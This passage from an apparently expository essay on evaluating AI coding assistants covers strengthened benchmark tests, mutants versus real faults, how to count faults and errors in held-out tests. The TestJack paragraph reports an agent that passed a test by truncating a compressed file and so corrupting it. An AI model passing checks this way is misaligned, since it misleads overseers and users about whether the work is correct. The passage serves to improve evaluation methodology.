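The evaluator knows about G to J only because the session is invented. In a real session, someone would have to look for them, and recent searches have found many faults in code that had passed its tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

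In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests written in advance will miss mistakes nobody expected. For each finished patch, one agent in their system lists what the task requires, looks for requirements the official tests don't check, and writes new tests for any the patch seems to violate. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent then judges whether the task required the behaviour it tests. In one case, a test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and an agent passed by cutting off the end of the file, which corrupted it.

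Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 patches that had passed (34.4%), which lowered the share of all attempts counted as successful from 50.6% to 33.2%. Yao and colleagues also tried a version that examines only a random sample of patches and runs any successful new test on every other patch for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the failures that the full version found, at 15.4% of the cost. It works because different agents often make the same mistake, so it would save less in a long session where the assistants' code has diverged.

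A search can still miss many faults. Just and colleagues used three tools to generate over 35,000 test suites from the corrected versions of their Java programs. Together, these suites detected only 198 of the 357 real faults. The tools are old, and current models may do much better, but an evaluator who reports "no faults found" should also report how extensive the search was.

### Artificial faults and real ones

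Planting faults gives the evaluator an exact list like A to J, but planted faults may be easier to find or fix than real ones. Researchers often plant a fault by making one small change to correct code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and call the result a mutant.

Just and colleagues tested whether mutants can substitute for real faults when judging a test suite. For 73% of the real faults, the developers' test that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Some of the remaining faults would have needed better ways of making mutants. But for 17% of the real faults, the researchers could think of no small change that would make a suitable mutant. These included mistakes in the method of calculation, which swapping a symbol can't imitate.

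Google uses mutants in code review. If a project's tests don't detect a mutant in changed code, the review tool shows it to the author and reviewers, who can ask for a better test. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) studied almost 15 million of these mutants and compared them with real, high-priority faults. They concluded that when developers introduced such faults, the tool would have shown them a relevant mutant, which might have prompted them to write a test that exposed the fault.

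These studies support using mutants to improve tests, but they don't show that mutants are as hard for an assistant to find or repair as real faults. Mahmud's results suggest that mutants are easier to find. On the same 42 circuit designs, the 12 models missed 28 of 504 mistakes made by code-writing models (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). His suggested explanation is that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's mistake sits in code written to look right. The models only had to judge the code, so the gap could differ for repairs.

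More elaborate artificial faults can be harder. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that agents inserted deliberately with bugs they introduced by accident while adding features. The accidental bugs were harder for all three models tested. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes models that learned to create bugs from the history of real fixes. The resulting tasks were harder than those in SWE-bench Verified and approached the difficulty of expert-designed tasks. But a hard task isn't necessarily realistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates planted bugs for realism from 1 to 5, and the lowest-rated are obvious sabotage with invented comments to justify it.

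Scores also depend on which model writes the bugs. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models fixed 83.1% of the bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex but 67.6% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who changed the source of the bugs between two tests could mistake this difference for a change in the assistant.

An alternative is to use real programs with several known faults. An, Yoon and Yoo (2021), in *Searching for Multi-Fault Programs in Defects4J*, took tests developers had written for later bugs and ran them on earlier versions of the same programs. If a test failed because of the same fault, the earlier version already contained it. Of 326 versions that researchers had treated as having one fault each, 311 had between two and 24.

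Callaghan and Fischer (2024), in *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs*, located these faults in the code and extended the method to Python. They report an average of 9.2 faults per version in the Java programs and 18.6 in the Python ones. The Python average comes mostly from pandas, a data analysis library whose versions average 45.3 faults. The other 16 projects average about five. These programs could supply real faults for a session like the invented one, but the list would include only faults that developers eventually found. The assistant's training data may also have included the later fixes.

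### Deciding what counts as one fault

The faults are harder to count than the letters A to K suggest. If the evaluator treats the return of A as a new fault, the number of reported faults that the assistant fixed fully and lastingly at the first attempt rises from five of seven to seven of eight. If the evaluator also treats the remaining failures for "ü" and "ñ" as a separate, unreported fault, the result becomes eight of eight. The program is the same in each case and still has five faults.

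The number of symptoms is a poor guide to the number of faults. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined crashes in cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled code. Testers often group crashes by the last few functions that were running. This method produced 595 groups for nine known bugs, and one bug accounted for 362 of them. About 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one crash from each group could have missed a bug.

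Researchers can instead use the fix to identify the fault. *FuzzerAid* (2022) assigns a crash to a bug if the developers' patch for that bug stops the crash. This works when each patch fixes one bug. But an assistant may rewrite a whole function in one turn, and this rule would then assign every failure that disappeared to a single fault. The evaluator therefore needs a small reference fix for each fault, written separately from the assistant's work. If the reference fix for fault A also removes the failure in turn 2, then A caused that failure too. Someone may have to adapt the fix first if the assistant has changed the code around it.

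Even a list of planted faults can give the wrong count. *Quantifying Faultiness* (2021) describes a small program with eight mutations and argues that it's wrong to count them as eight faults. For example, one mutation might hide another, or a single correction might fix both. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reduces this problem by keeping planted bugs several lines apart, but real faults may be closer together.

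Evaluators can report both the number of faults and the share of inputs that still fail. That share doesn't depend on where one fault ends and another begins, but it does depend on how evaluators choose the inputs.

### When the held-out tests are wrong

If the shop accepts only Spanish names, but the evaluator's held-out test for D uses a German name with "ü", a complete fix would fail that test and count as partial. Mistakes like this are common even in widely used benchmarks.

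OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from open-source projects, were broken. Human reviewers and the company's AI-assisted review often disagreed about the details. For example, human reviewers most often blamed weak tests in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the tasks. In 141 of these, the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. One test expected the name "Sample", although an assistant following the instructions would produce "Sample.app". Another 34 had inadequate tests, and 247 had problems in the grading software or its setup. Not all 480 tasks would have produced a wrong score, since the researchers also changed some instructions that had no defect.

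Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours checking the tests, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged for close review. Checking a multi-turn test would take longer because the correct behaviour can change after every request.

Errors in tests matter more as assistants improve. If an assistant solves 98% of tasks correctly and the tests wrongly reject 2% of correct solutions, about half of its recorded failures are actually correct solutions. Errors can also make reviewers look worse than they are. Mahmud found that six of his original 120 "faulty" designs worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the faults the models had apparently missed.

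Running a new test on a known correct solution catches some of these errors, but that solution may pass only because the test checks for one of its incidental details. Dan and colleagues therefore had a second engineer write a solution from each revised instruction, without seeing the original task or the reference solution. They kept a revision only if the new solution passed.

Evaluators should check failed sessions as well as successful ones. TestJack examines only patches that passed, so it can lower an assistant's score but never raise it.
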